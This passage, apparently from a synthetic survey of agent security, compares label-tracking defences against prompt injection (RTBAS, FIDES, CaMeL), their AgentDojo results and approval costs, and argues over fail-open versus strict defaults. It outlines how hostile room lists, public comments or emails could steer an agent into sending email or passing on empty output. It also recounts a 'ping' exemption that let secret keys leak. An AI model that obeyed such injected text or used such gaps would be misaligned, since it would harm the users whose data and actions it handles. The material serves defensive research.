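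**Selective tracking in RTBAS.** *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the relevant inputs before the model writes its next call. The choice can be made by a second language model or by a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the context affects the output. RTBAS combines the labels of the chosen parts and hides everything with a more restrictive label than the combined one. If the call would still break the policy, RTBAS asks the user to approve it.

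RTBAS either hides labelled text or counts its label, so a wrong choice can't let hostile labelled text influence a call unnoticed. But it treats unlabelled parts of the context as public and trusted, so it never hides them or asks for approval because of them. In Noor's case, this default would reduce the approvals to zero, but it would also let a hostile room list through without approval.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Zhong and colleagues skipped any call that would have needed approval. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the second model and 7.4% with the attention scores. It fell most on the chat tasks, since many require the agent to act on the contents of a web page. One office test contained a possible injection in text wrongly labelled as the user's own, and RTBAS didn't track it. Neither default would have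 helped, because the text already had a label.

The researchers also wrote 37 tasks to test confidentiality, set in payment, flight-booking and shopping applications. Asking before every call led to needless requests in 11 of them. RTBAS reduced this to three with the second model and six with the attention scores. But both versions failed to ask in four tasks where the researchers thought the agent needed private data and the user's consent. When RTBAS hides data that a task needs, the data doesn't leak, but the agent carries on without it. These four cases are probably examples of the silent failures that Wang and colleagues describe.

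RTBAS roughly doubled the running cost and time. On the banking tasks, the average cost rose from 1.5 cents to about 3 cents, and the time from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7.

FIDES and CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. In Noor's case, a quarantined model could pick a room from the list, and the agent could pass that choice to the booking tool without the planning model reading it. The planning model's context would stay trusted, so the later steps would need no approval.

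Costa and colleagues also tested a stricter planner that could pass hidden results between tools but not read them. No attack succeeded against it, even without label checks, but it completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the application. They classified about 20 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks as impossible to plan without seeing what the tools return. Most of these are in banking and chat, where the agent's next step depends on instructions in a file or message.

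Hiding text also doesn't guarantee a correct result. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send without reading. A policy requiring trusted arguments would stop this but bring back many of the approvals.

### The case for trusting low-risk tools

Most unlabelled tools are probably harmless. A weather service or a currency converter can't send email or delete files, and asking the user to approve seven later actions because the agent checked the weather looks absurd. Needless requests also teach people to click without reading, which weakens the requests that matter. If the interruptions are too annoying, an organization may turn the tracker off altogether. Microsoft paused its Office macro block for several weeks after feedback from users. On this view, a developer should reserve the strict default for tools known to read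 strangers' text.

The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance that unlabelled data in a task contains an attack that would work, $q$ the chance that the user stops it when asked, and $H$ the harm it would do. If the stricter default adds $s$ approvals that cost $c$ each, it is worth using when

$$p\,q\,H > s\,c.$$

Suppose an approval takes ten seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour, so seven approvals cost about $1.17, and an attack would cause $10,000 of damage. If the user always catches the attack, the stricter default pays for itself once more than one task in about 8,600 contains one. If the user catches only two in seven, the threshold rises to one in about 2,450. Fatigue therefore strengthens the case for the fail-open default. But $p$, the share of tasks that contain an attack, isn't fixed, because attackers who discover an unlabelled path will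 start to use it.

The main weakness of the argument is that it equates a tool's own effects with the effects of its output. The weather service can't send email, but if its reports include comments from the public, a stranger's comment can cause the model to send an email. Both the risk and the number of approvals depend on which sinks the agent can reach afterwards. If none of them is protected, the agent asks for no approvals under either default. The fail-open default saves approvals only when a protected sink follows, which is also when hostile text can do damage.

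Developers can also be wrong about which tools are low-risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how Claude Code's exemption for `ping` left a way to leak secret keys, though it had looked reasonable because the command only tests a network connection. Wang and colleagues trace every public incident in their collection to products that allowed all actions until the user restricted them. This only indirectly supports a strict default, because these products were fail-open about permissions, not labels, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many similar products had no incident.

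A safer way to reduce approvals is to relax the requirements of low-risk sinks and keep the strict default for data. A room booking and an entry in a staff-only calendar are both easy to cancel. If both tools accept an untrusted context, Noor's case needs five approvals instead of seven, and malicious instructions in the room list still can't make the agent order a laptop or send an email without the user's consent. In the FIDES experiment, the ordinary agent completed as many travel tasks with label checks as without them, which shows how much this approach can save.

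For a calculator, whose output depends only on its input, the inheritance rule in FIDES is enough.
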